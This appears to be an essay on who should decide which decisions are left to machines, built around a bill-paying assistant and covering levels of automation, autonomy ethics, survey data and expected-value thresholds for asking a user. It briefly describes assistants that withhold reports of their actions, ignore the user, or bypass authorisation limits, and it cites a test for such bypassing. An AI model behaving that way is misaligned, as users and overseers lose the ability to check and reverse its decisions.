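# Who should decide which decisions are left to machines

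## The boundary between human and machine decisions, and who can draw it

Software now trades shares, drives cars, sorts job applicants and decides loan applications, often with no one supervising individual cases. In each use, someone has already decided that the software may act alone, and within what limits. Research on dividing work between people and machines goes back decades, and much of it has examined which tasks suit each. Who has the power to divide the work is a separate question. It could be the person who uses the system, the person the system makes decisions about, a company or public authority, or the system itself.

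Suppose a software company builds an assistant that pays household bills, and a bank offers it to its customers. One of them, Anna, switches it on for the house she owns, where Ben rents a room. The assistant reads the bills, pays them from Anna's account and works out Ben's share. If Ben pays late, it takes the money from his security deposit. The software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, Anna is the user, and Ben is an affected person.

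Anna's assistant decides whether to pay her electricity bills, while Anna decides whether to sign new contracts. Someone chose that division. The boundary is the line between the decisions a machine makes on its own and those a person makes, and boundary-setting authority is the power to draw or move that line. A person can have this authority without making the individual decisions, and vice versa. Anna can leave every payment to the assistant and still hold all the boundary-setting authority, provided she can take over any payment decision whenever she wants. If the bank blocks automatic payments above 500 euros, she decides about the large bills herself, but the bank set that boundary.

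Software engineers have begun to treat the boundary as something to specify in its own right. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that developers sort a system's actions into three tiers: those it may take without review, those it may only propose until a person approves, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. In their example, software that coordinates hospital discharges may read a patient's chart on its own and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but may never sign the discharge order. Anna's assistant might likewise pay the usual water bill, propose a cheaper electricity contract, and never borrow money. They developed the scheme with advice from two practitioners and have not yet tested it on working systems. They also observe that developers tend to make these choices inside prompts, tool definitions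 and runtime policies, including choices as small as how often a system retries before it gives up. A user who never sees those files has no say in what the software may do with her money.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Some of the confusion about this power comes from the word "autonomy". *Autonomy*, a guide from the University of Queensland's law school, explains that in philosophy, ethics and law the word means self-government, in which an entity makes and follows its own rules of conduct. Engineers, more modestly, call a system autonomous if it performs a task without real-time interaction with a human operator, even though its designers and operators still set its goals. According to the guide, people in regulatory debates misunderstand each other because they define the term differently.

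In the engineering sense, autonomy also applies to tasks rather than whole machines. An autopilot that holds course and altitude makes an aircraft autonomous in flight but not in navigation, and an aircraft that lands itself still needs people to refuel it. The boundary can also shift within one task, as when an aircraft plans its own route except where the risk is higher.

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by reasons and values they endorse. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, Prunkl divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values be their own and not the product of manipulation. Agency requires the freedom and meaningful options to make choices and carry them out in important parts of life.

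Prunkl argues that a machine can run unsupervised without reducing anyone's autonomy, although using the word "autonomy" for both machines and people makes it easy to suppose otherwise. In her example, Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. John now makes all the decisions about the food, yet Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, since she asked voluntarily and knew what she was asking. Prunkl applies the same reasoning to AI. It works well for people who delegate a decision, but less well for those who delegated nothing, and Prunkl accepts that automated loan decisions can seriously narrow an applicant's options. She attributes the harm in such cases to how and in what context people use the system, not to the fact that it runs without supervision.

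The engineering sense of "autonomous" gives no support to the idea that a machine is entitled to decide, though the word can also suggest this because a self-governing person has a claim to decide about her own affairs. A case for letting machines draw the boundary has to rest on other grounds, for instance that they draw it more accurately.

Even among engineers, "autonomy" covers two properties. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) separates self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without outside help, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided is self-sufficient, while a Mars rover tightly controlled by NASA engineers has little self-directedness. Anna's assistant could be able to do every step of paying a bill and still have no self-directedness, because it pays only on her command. Because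 no person or machine is wholly free of outside help or control, *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, treats autonomy as a relation between people and systems. It also repeats an earlier judgment that "autonomous systems" is strictly a misnomer. The term is still used as shorthand for systems that carry out a task without a person intervening in real time.

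### Permission and independence

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software agents in supply chains, uses "authority" for the decisions an agent has permission to make and "autonomy" for how independently it makes them in practice. If Anna permits the assistant to pay every bill in the house but it stops to ask her about most of them, it has wide authority and little autonomy. The opposite case is more troubling. If the assistant may only propose payments, but Anna approves forty of them a month without reading any, the assistant is in practice deciding what gets paid, even though the decision is formally hers.

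*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made between formal and real authority in firms. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the right to sign off.

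*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most advanced AI models, suggests a test for decisions that a company reserves for its staff. The company plants deliberately flawed proposals among those its AI agents submit and counts how many the staff override. A low count would indicate that people approve proposals without judging them. The paper also covers whether agents ever bypass their authorisation limits, which would mean acting with more autonomy than they have been granted. An agent can also have less authority than its role seems to imply. In scientific teams of AI agents, according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), an agent with the role of critic may identify a problem but have no authority to stop the work.

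### The ten levels of automation

A well-known scale describes ten levels at which people and computers can share a decision. Sheridan and Verplank devised it for remotely operated underwater machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table pairs the condensed version that Johnson and colleagues reproduce with one of Anna's electricity bills.

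| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Anna reads the bill and pays it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The assistant lists every possible date and account |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends Friday, from the current account |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | It pays on Friday if Anna agrees |
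| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays on Friday unless Anna objects by Thursday |
| 7 | Acts, then necessarily informs the human | It pays and notifies Anna |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | It pays, and reports the payment if Anna asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | It pays, and decides whether Anna hears of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | It pays, whatever Anna wants |

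Up to level 5, the assistant pays nothing without Anna's consent, and at level 6 she can still stop the payment. From level 7 the assistant acts first. At levels 7 and 8 she can find out what it did and decide that she should handle electricity bills herself again. At level 9 she may never get that chance, because the assistant also decides whether to tell her about the payment, and people who don't know how a machine is using a power have little reason to take it back. The assistant has therefore gained some of the authority to set the boundary along with the task, though Anna may never have meant to hand it over. At level 10 she has none of that authority left, and only someone else, such as the bank, could still move the boundary.

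Power can also shift to the machine at lower levels. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a true order, because a computer that only fetches the options may filter them, and the person may have no other way of knowing what they are. If an assistant at level 3 shows Anna three of forty electricity contracts and she cannot find the rest, she has already lost much of the real authority over the decision, even though she chooses among the three.

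Later readers also applied the scale too broadly. As Johnson and colleagues point out, its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". A level can describe one payment but not the assistant as a whole, which might pay bills at level 7, handle new contracts at level 4 and deduct money from Ben's deposit at level 9. More automation also doesn't have to mean less human control, although a single scale implies that it does. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" and urges designers to seek high levels of both. Anna would have both if the assistant did all the work and she could inspect, adjust and reverse any of it.

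The level of automation also does not show who chose it. Anna may have picked level 7 for herself, or the bank may have set it for every customer. Automation is called adaptable if the human operator can change the level, and adaptive if the system can.

### Four candidates

As *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it, delegating a task includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Somebody must hold that authority before any of it can pass to a machine, and the situation in Anna's household depends on who does.

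If Anna has the power to set the boundary, the arrangement is self-determination by the user. She might let the assistant pay anything under 200 euros and send her the rest, and change the figure whenever she likes. Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of arrangement. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, including personal finance, with each respondent judging one task per area. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting AI do much of a task while people stayed involved, kept oversight or had the final say. They were readier to automate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health, so Anna may want a different boundary for medical appointments than for bills. These are stated preferences about imagined cases, and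 people may behave differently once an assistant is saving them an hour a week.

An institution can draw the line for many households at once. The provider might build the assistant so that it can never borrow money, the bank might cap automatic payments, and a legislature might require that a person review every deduction from a tenant's deposit. Collective determination is when a legislature, regulator or workforce draws the boundary for everyone it covers. Providers and deployers draw theirs by private decision, and a customer who objects may have to find another product.

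Institutions sometimes use this power to keep decisions with the user. Under a design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), automated systems must not remove the user from the command role, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. A company can also limit what it delegates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI developers disclose which consequential go/no-go decisions they commit never to delegate to AI agents.

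Under machine determination, Anna sets no threshold, and the assistant judges for itself which bills need her decision. It pays a heating bill a third above the usual amount because January was cold, but refers a much smaller bill to her because the payee's account number has changed. A rule written by Anna could also send her some bills and not others, but the assistant would then be applying her criteria.

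These arrangements can nest. The law may set outer limits, the provider and the bank may add their own, Anna may choose a setting within them, and the assistant may use its judgement within that setting. The hard cases arise when two parties want the line in different places.

Self-determination can also mean that the affected person draws the boundary, but Ben and Anna are both affected and may want it drawn differently. Anna gains from automatic deductions from Ben's deposit, which save her time and an awkward conversation. Ben might insist that a human decide whenever money is to leave his deposit, because he may think that her electric car ran up the bill and want someone to hear him out first. The same deduction can't be both automatic and decided by a human, so letting the individual decide doesn't resolve the conflict unless someone specifies which individual.

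In lending, too, a bank's staff operate the system and the applicant lives with the result. Prunkl finds a related ambiguity in Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" model, under which humans should freely choose which decisions to delegate to AI and be able to reverse the choice. Those humans could be users, operators, citizens or everyone, and Prunkl expects the demands on system design and governance to differ radically depending on which is meant. When the assistant pays Anna's own phone bill, she is both the user and the person affected, so the ambiguity does no harm. Cases like this are probably much of the reason that leaving the choice to the user is appealing.

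## The case for letting people decide what to delegate

Few people would object if Anna decided for herself how much of the work on her phone bill to leave to the assistant. Writers on AI ethics have made this intuition a general principle.

### Three published versions

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of principles for AI and found that much of their content fitted the four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. In medicine, autonomy is a person's right to decide which treatment to receive or refuse. Patients usually lose this power against their will, when they no longer have the mental capacity to use it. People who adopt AI give up some of their decision-making power willingly, so Floridi and colleagues define autonomy as the power to decide whether to decide. Under this "decide-to-delegate" model, which Prunkl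 finds ambiguous, people should cede a decision only where other reasons, such as efficacy, outweigh the loss of control. They should also keep the power to override the machine, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

One of the six sets was the Asilomar AI Principles, developed with the support of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Its human control principle is that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, to achieve objectives that humans have chosen. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about this principle. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene wasn't sure what would violate it. People build AI systems, so in some sense a person has delegated every decision that a system makes. Greene took the principle to mean that people should delegate consciously. For example, someone who controls a walking robot has accepted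 that the robot will choose where each foot lands.

Greene expected this to become harder as machines grow more flexible. An employee told to solve a problem knows, without further instruction, not to break the law or spend all the company's money on it. With a machine that can act in open-ended ways, he asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

The third version is in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its General Conference adopted in November 2021 and which member states apply voluntarily. It accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works well, but it leaves humans to decide whether to cede control, which they may do only in limited contexts. It also says that, as a rule, life-and-death decisions should stay with humans, and that a human should make the final decision wherever the effects are irreversible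 or hard to reverse.

All three versions rule out a machine that gives itself the authority to decide what gets delegated. But they don't imply that Anna should have that authority, since a legislature or a bank's board is also made up of humans. UNESCO counts public oversight as a form of human oversight, and Floridi and colleagues want the public to help assess which tasks society should not delegate to AI. The claim that the individual should decide needs a further argument, which usually starts from personal autonomy.

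### The argument from personal autonomy

The argument runs as follows:

1. Governing one's own life includes choosing which choices to make oneself.
2. Delegation respects this only if the person chose it and can take it back.
3. If someone else controls the boundary, the person can neither choose the delegation nor take it back.
4. So the individual should hold boundary-setting authority over decisions about her own life.

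Letting people decide what to delegate is a plausible starting point because nobody can make every decision personally. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) quotes a definition of self-government that includes making important decisions about one's life, by one's own values, "where one sees fit". Those last words leave room for delegation and count against a rule that forbids it. If the law made Anna approve every bill by hand, she would lose some control over how she spends her time.

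Having the choice matters more for some decisions than for others. Laitinen and Sahlgren use an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor: limits on religious freedom are serious, while red traffic lights hardly affect anyone's autonomy, though both restrict what people may do. Anna would lose a good deal if the bank decided whether the assistant may answer her sister's messages, but nothing worth protecting if it decided how often the assistant retries a failed payment.

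Anna's choice of boundary also has to be authentic, in Prunkl's sense that it reflects her own values and not someone's manipulation. This is a problem for software that infers the boundary from behaviour. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that recommendation systems typically track what people want at the moment and miss what they want to want. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. An assistant might infer from Anna's clicks that she likes having it order clothes for her, even though she has been trying for months to buy fewer.

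Laitinen and Sahlgren's account also suggests that having the authority to decide what to delegate isn't sufficient for self-government, though it may be necessary. For them, full autonomy includes using one's capacity to decide as well as having it. A person who could form her own judgement but defers blindly to an authority is not governing herself, even if nobody forced her to defer. Like Prunkl, they accept that deliberate, uncoerced delegation is compatible with autonomy. But if Anna had full authority over what to delegate and handed over everything without thinking, she would govern very little of her life.

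#### Chosen and reversible

Delegation has to be voluntary, but it can be hard to say when it is. Prunkl changes her shopping example so that Sarah has no time at all and is forced to ask John for help, which no longer seems voluntary. Yet everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. Prunkl therefore asks whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. If Anna's bank closed her branch and began charging for every payment made by hand, we could judge little from her agreement to use the assistant. We would need to know why the bank did this and what alternatives she had.

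The choice must also be informed. Floridi and colleagues hold that a person choosing whether to delegate a decision to an AI needs to know how it would act in her place. It is also unclear whether someone who approves things out of habit has made a choice at all.

The case for reversibility is that people are entitled to change their minds. Laitinen and Sahlgren write that autonomy does not require people to conform fully to their past choices, although a considered revision differs from a whim. If Anna could never revoke a delegation, she would be bound by a decision she made years ago, even if she would decide differently today.

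However, revoking a delegation doesn't undo what the machine has already done. If Anna stops automatic payments this afternoon, she may still be unable to recover the money that left her account this morning. This hardly matters for bills, because she regains control over next month's. But if she had authorised the assistant to sell her house, revoking that authority after the sale would be useless. UNESCO's rule about irreversible effects helps because it keeps a person in control before the machine acts.

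#### How strong the conclusion is

The third step is too strong. The bank can choose the assistant's initial settings without taking anything from Anna, as long as she can find and change them. Her complaint would be about settings that she cannot change.

Even then, her choice might not prevail. Laitinen and Sahlgren regard respect for autonomy as a stringent duty that only weightier considerations can override. They think that deciding for an adult, for her own good, violates this duty but can be justified if at least four conditions hold: she faces substantial and preventable harm, the interference is highly likely to prevent it, the benefit outweighs the risks of interfering, and no less restrictive measure would work.

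The bank's block on automatic payments above 500 euros meets every condition except possibly the last. A fraudulent invoice could empty Anna's account, the block would probably stop it, and approving the occasional large bill takes her a few minutes. But if a limit that she could lift after reading a warning would protect her about as well, the bank should use that instead. The argument from autonomy therefore creates a strong presumption in Anna's favour, which the bank has to rebut with evidence about harm.

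The comparison with medicine suggests another limit, since a patient can refuse an operation but cannot make a surgeon perform one. Likewise, Anna's claim to keep a decision for herself is easier to defend than a claim that the software company must build any setting she wants. Still, on Prunkl's account, agency requires meaningful options, and Anna would have little choice if every bank offered either full automation or none.

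### Giving the power away

If Anna may choose which decisions to make herself, perhaps she may also hand over that choice, for example by telling the assistant to work out which bills need her attention. This too is a decision about her own life, and it would be odd to forbid it in order to protect her power to decide. Yet Floridi and colleagues write that humans should always retain the power to decide which decisions to take.

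The two positions are compatible if the assistant draws the line from day to day and Anna can take that job back whenever she is unhappy with the result. She can only do this meaningfully if she can see how the assistant has been drawing the line. Greene's worry also becomes more pressing, because Anna has delegated the choice of limits. Someone who delegates payments can at least write down a few limits, but much of what Anna would object to may never have crossed her mind.

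Now suppose she could not revoke it. John Stuart Mill discussed the most extreme form of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he defended the law's refusal to enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that we leave people's voluntary acts alone out of regard for their liberty. A person who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him dispose of himself. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

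Mill saw that this reasoning applied much more widely. He did not treat every binding promise as void, because ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. But he doubted that any promise, except those about money or things with monetary value, should leave people no freedom at all to back out.

His argument applies almost unchanged to a person who permanently hands all her decisions to a machine, including whether she may ever decide again. Once she had agreed, she would have no freedom of choice left for others to respect.

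Mill's argument about slavery carries over poorly to Anna's bills. Slavery takes away all of a person's freedom, while permanently handing over the electricity bill would leave Anna free in everything else. Courts also enforced a master's control over a slave, but no court will order Anna to obey her assistant. Mill exempted money matters, too, and those include bills. But the usual reason for holding people to agreements about money is that the other party relies on them, and the assistant loses nothing if Anna changes her mind. The software company might lose something if she had signed up for five years. That would justify charging her for leaving early, but it would hardly justify continuing to pay her bills against her will.

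Mill was asking which promises the law should uphold. If he was right, courts and companies should refuse to hold a person to a total and irrevocable delegation, even if she agreed to it freely. Some ability to reverse the delegation would then be a protection she could not waive, and an institution would have to maintain it. In this extreme case, her self-determination would depend on a limit she did not set. Mill otherwise opposed interfering with adults for their own good, and his readers still dispute whether this exception is consistent with the rest of his view.

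### Binding one's later self

People often restrict their own later choices for good reasons. Floridi and colleagues give the examples of a dieter who gives up chocolate and a person who sets an alarm, and suggest that AI could help people, and whole societies, keep such commitments. They call this "self-nudging" and consider it the only form of nudging that preserves autonomy.

Suppose Anna gambles online. One calm Sunday, she tells her AI assistant to block all transfers to betting sites for six months, whatever she says later. On Friday night, she orders it to lift the block. If the assistant obeys, the block won't stop her from gambling, but if it refuses, she can't take back the decision she delegated until the six months are over.

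The dieter can still go to the shop for chocolate and the sleeper can switch off the alarm, so those examples don't settle the question. Laitinen and Sahlgren's account is more helpful because it treats addiction and weakness of will as obstacles to self-government. On that view, Sunday's instruction may express Anna's values better than Friday's. But by the third month she might have thought it over carefully and decided that she no longer needs the block, and the assistant can't reliably tell a craving from a change of mind.

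A delay would deal with much of this. If the block ends three days after she asks, a passing urge has time to fade, and she can still end the block if she has thought it through. The delegation stays reversible, though not immediately. Floridi and colleagues require only that a delegation remain overridable "in principle", which leaves room for a waiting period. Three days could be too long if the assistant mistook her landlord or plumber for a betting company, so the delay should cover only the payments she meant to block. It also matters that the block was Anna's idea, because a bank that imposed it would have to meet the four conditions for overriding her choice.

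### Losing the skill to take a decision back

Anna can also keep her authority but lose the ability to use it. Floridi and colleagues illustrate reversibility with a pilot who switches off the autopilot. This only helps if the pilot can still fly. The same article names aviation and medical diagnosis as fields where the loss of human skill could create dangerous vulnerabilities if an AI system malfunctions or is attacked.

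Laitinen and Sahlgren, following the philosopher John Danaher, think no general verdict is possible. It depends on what part the task plays in the person's life, whether she may need the ability again, and whether the loss stays in one area or spreads to others. If Anna forgets how to compare electricity tariffs, she can relearn it in an afternoon or ask a friend. But if she no longer has any idea what her household can afford, she will also decide less well about her job, her house and Ben's rent. The worst skill to lose is probably the ability to judge whether the assistant is doing a good job, because she needs it to decide whether to take back any of the tasks.

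How quickly such skills fade is an empirical question that can't be settled by these philosophical arguments. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which knowledge workers who were more confident in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This finding is suggestive, but people who make less effort have not necessarily become less able. John Havens, who led an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineering association IEEE, described a related danger to Conn. He said that when a system works 99 per cent of the time, people stop paying attention and struggle to refocus when something goes wrong.

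Compulsory practice is one remedy for lost skill, and it is easy to justify for pilots, whose mistakes would harm their passengers. Making Anna do her bills by hand every December to keep up her skill would be petty paternalism. Her assistant could instead offer to let her do a bill herself now and then, and she could decline.

### What people want to keep

The case so far rests on what self-government requires, but there is also evidence about which decisions people would leave to machines and how much they care about being in control.

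Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to the entire task (4). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. Respondents chose the entire task in only 15 per cent of answers and none of it in 16 per cent.

They then estimated which attitudes went with a preference for more automation. The coefficients below show the difference in preferred level, on the 0 to 4 scale, for each additional point on a five-point attitude scale, with the other factors held constant. For earlier use of AI, the comparison is between people who had used it for that task and people who had not. The odds ratios come from a second model with fewer controls, and a value above 1 means higher odds of choosing a higher level of automation.

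| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | 0.473 | 3.03 |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a joint team | 0.200 | 1.64 |
| Having used AI for the task before | 0.164 | 1.42 |
| Expecting to save money | 0.074 | 1.36 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.077 | 0.80 |
| Privacy concern (not statistically significant) | 0.003 | 0.95 |

Trust has by far the strongest association, about six times that of worry about fulfilment per point on the scale. This suggests that people keep many tasks for themselves because they doubt the machine, and may delegate more of them as machines improve. Better machines wouldn't relieve the worry about fulfilment, because someone who likes planning her own holidays would still want to do it even if a machine could do it flawlessly. These associations come from a single survey, though, and don't show that raising trust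 would change anyone's preference.

In the adjusted model, respondents' ratings of how much a task affected their long-term well-being or identity did not predict how much they wanted to automate it, though a philosopher might expect people to keep the decisions that shape who they are for themselves. The model also controlled for the area of life, which may have hidden part of the effect.

The written answers also call for caution. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise respondents' wish to have AI do the work while people keep authority over it, but only 8.8 per cent of the answers they could classify explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say for a person. By comparison, 66.2 per cent asked for help or collaboration, and 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Many respondents may have taken their final say for granted. The question went only to people who wanted at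 least some automation, and the sample as a whole was unusually comfortable with AI.

At work, people also seem to want a larger role than the technology requires. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, studied 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. A person can have good reasons to do something that a machine could do without her, so this gap doesn't show that the workers are wrong.

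Both surveys covered how much a machine should do, but not who people think should decide that. A 2025 Pew Research Center poll, which Wheeler and colleagues also cite, comes closer to that second question. A majority of US adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

#### Paying for control

Surveys can't easily show whether people value control for itself, because someone who keeps a decision may expect to make it better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives. Participants played a game for money in which they could make a decision themselves or pass it to another player. The experiment found the point at which each participant was indifferent between the two. At that point, keeping control and delegating each amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. The researchers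 later asked the same participants to put a price on those gambles when neither involved keeping or delegating a decision.

Most people put a higher price on the gamble that came from delegating than on the one that came from keeping control, though in the game they had treated delegating as no better. If they had cared only about the money, they would have priced the two equally. They had therefore been willing to give up some expected benefit to keep control.

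Ferreira's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* reports later experiments in France and Japan that tested three possible motives for valuing control: a desire for independence from others, a desire for power and a desire for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either. This could matter for AI, because someone who mainly dislikes being subject to another person's will might be happy to hand a decision to software, while someone who wants to rely on herself gives up that self-reliance whether a person or a machine takes over. However, the experiments were about control among people.

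In the game that Bartling and colleagues designed, participants could always choose whether to delegate, and they paid to keep the decision itself. The game therefore measured how much people value making a decision, which is slightly different from how much they value the authority to set the boundary. A person might care a great deal about making certain decisions but very little about who sets the boundary, as long as it ends up where she wants it.

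### Why a preference is not yet a right

Even if perfect evidence showed that everyone wants control over the boundary, it wouldn't follow that they have a right to it. A right imposes duties on other people, who need a better reason to accept those duties than that someone would enjoy the result. Some managers like having power over their staff, and Anna may like deciding about Ben's deposit, but neither preference shows that they should have the final word.

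People's rights also should not change with their preferences. If people delegate more as they come to trust AI, a right based on their wish for control would weaken as the software improved. It would also be weakest for those who have learned to expect little. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid both problems by basing the right on people's capacity to govern themselves, including capacities that others have kept them from developing. A woman brought up to leave all financial decisions to her husband may not want to choose what an assistant does with her money, but she has the same claim to choose as Anna.

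The experiments are still relevant to what institutions should do, because if people will give up money to keep a decision, they lose something when an institution gives that decision to a machine, even if the machine decides just as well. A bank would miss this loss if it compared its assistant with its customers only on late fees and missed payments.

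## What it means for a machine to set the boundary

If Anna tells her assistant to work out which bills need her attention, the result depends on how the software company built it. The assistant might refer every bill above a fixed amount to her, which leaves it almost nothing to judge. It might estimate how likely each payment is to be right and refer the doubtful ones, or learn from past cases which bills Anna handles better than it does. Or it might have no rule and judge each bill as it comes. Each design gives the machine more say over the boundary than the one before, and makes it harder for people to predict where the boundary will fall.

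### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Researchers differ on how much control the user of an adaptive system keeps. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, uses Scerbo's 2001 distinction between adaptable automation, whose level only the user can change, and adaptive automation, whose level both the user and the system can change. If Anna is on holiday and her assistant moves itself from level 5 to level 7 because she hasn't opened the app for a week, the automation is adaptive.

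*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) defines the terms slightly differently. In its account of soldiers supervising robotic vehicles, an adaptive system determines and carries out the changes itself. By Scerbo's definition, Anna can put the assistant back to level 5 while she is on holiday, but she might not be able to if the system controls all the changes. So a system described as adaptive has some authority to set the boundary, but the user may not have kept any.

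Parasuraman and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a system that changes its own level of automation is harder to predict, while a person who has to change the level herself has one more thing to do. Several experiments have compared the two arrangements.

An adaptive system can also give work back to people. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a rule that returns a task to the human operator when the operator's workload falls below a set value, to keep people alert and in practice. Anna's assistant might likewise leave her the water bill because she approved the last thirty payments within a second of seeing them. She might be grateful, or feel that it is not the assistant's place to give her chores.

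### Triggers that people write

In the simplest adaptive systems, people specify an event in advance and the machine changes the level of automation when it occurs. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe how this could work on a warship, where the crew has to identify every ship and aircraft the sensors detect. If the crew still hasn't identified a contact when it comes within a set range, the machine intervenes. The crew may have been distracted, or may have judged the contact unimportant when it was far away.

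The same trigger can lead to different amounts of automation. Inagaki distinguishes emergency logic, under which the automation starts without any human involvement, from executive logic, under which the machine prepares everything but a person must approve the last step. The Aegis naval combat system offers both. In one mode, it does everything needed to engage a target except press the fire button, which an operator must do. In another, it defends the ship without waiting for an operator, who might not finish the required steps in time.

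Other triggers depend on the state of the person. In an experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues report, participants supervised simulated robotic vehicles while also watching a map for changes. When a participant noticed fewer than half of the changes, the software took over identifying targets. Bailey and colleagues used scalp electrodes to measure brain waves. Their system calculated an index of mental engagement from the strength of different waves and updated it every two seconds. It used the index to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control.

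Such measurements are an imperfect guide to when someone needs help. Performance drops only after an overload has begun. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that bodily signals also lag, and may indicate a heavy workload in someone who is coping well through extra effort. If the trigger is too sensitive, the task may pass between person and machine so often that the switching does harm.

With all these triggers, the machine takes the measurement, but people have already decided what should follow from it. Inagaki observes that designers can write such strategies as if-then rules, which a computer could apply without help. A rule that sends Anna every bill over 200 euros is of the same kind. It is easy to understand, but it wastes her time on a large, familiar heating bill and lets through a small fraudulent one.

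### A threshold for confidence

An assistant could instead act when it is confident enough and refer the remaining cases to a person. The confidence it needs depends on the stakes. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out this threshold for LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut could not be certain that a user wanted an appointment, so it compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing.

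Suppose Anna's assistant has a bill in front of it and estimates a probability p that she would want it paid. If she would, paying gives her a benefit B compared with leaving the bill unpaid, including any late fee she avoids. If she would not, paying causes her a loss L. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of paying is

pB − (1 − p)L

and the assistant should pay when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives

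p > L / (L + B).

If a wrong payment would cost Anna 90 and a right one would gain her 10, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90, so the assistant should pay only if it is more than 90 per cent sure the payment is right. If the loss were also 10, perhaps because the payee refunds mistakes promptly, the threshold would fall to 10/20, or 0.50. The threshold here depends only on the ratio of L to B, so doubling both would not change it.

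#### Adding the option to ask

The assistant can also ask Anna. Suppose she always answers correctly and the interruption reduces her payoff by 1. She gains 10 if she would want the bill paid and says yes, and nothing if she says no. The interruption takes away 1 in either case, so the expected value of asking is pB − 1.

Asking is better than doing nothing when pB is greater than 1, which with B at 10 means p above 0.10. Asking is better than paying straight away when the expected loss from a wrong payment, (1 − p)L, is greater than 1. With L at 90, that means p below 1 − 1/90, or about 0.989. The assistant should therefore leave the bill alone when p is below 0.10, ask when it is between 0.10 and 0.989, and pay without asking when it is higher.

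The same calculation gives different boundaries for other values.

| Loss L | Benefit B | Cost of asking | Do nothing below | Ask between | Pay without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.944 | 0.944 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | Never | 0.90 |

When the penalty for asking Anna is low, she decides nearly all the uncertain cases. As the penalty rises, the range in which the assistant consults her shrinks from both ends, and at a penalty of 9 it disappears. A software company that assumes its customers hate interruptions will therefore build an assistant that makes more of their decisions than a company that doesn't, even if both think a wrong payment would be equally bad.

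The calculation also depends on Anna reading the question. If she approves everything out of habit, asking leads to the same payments as not asking and interrupts her each time. The assistant would do better to stop asking, or to find a way of asking that she takes seriously.

#### Who supplies the numbers

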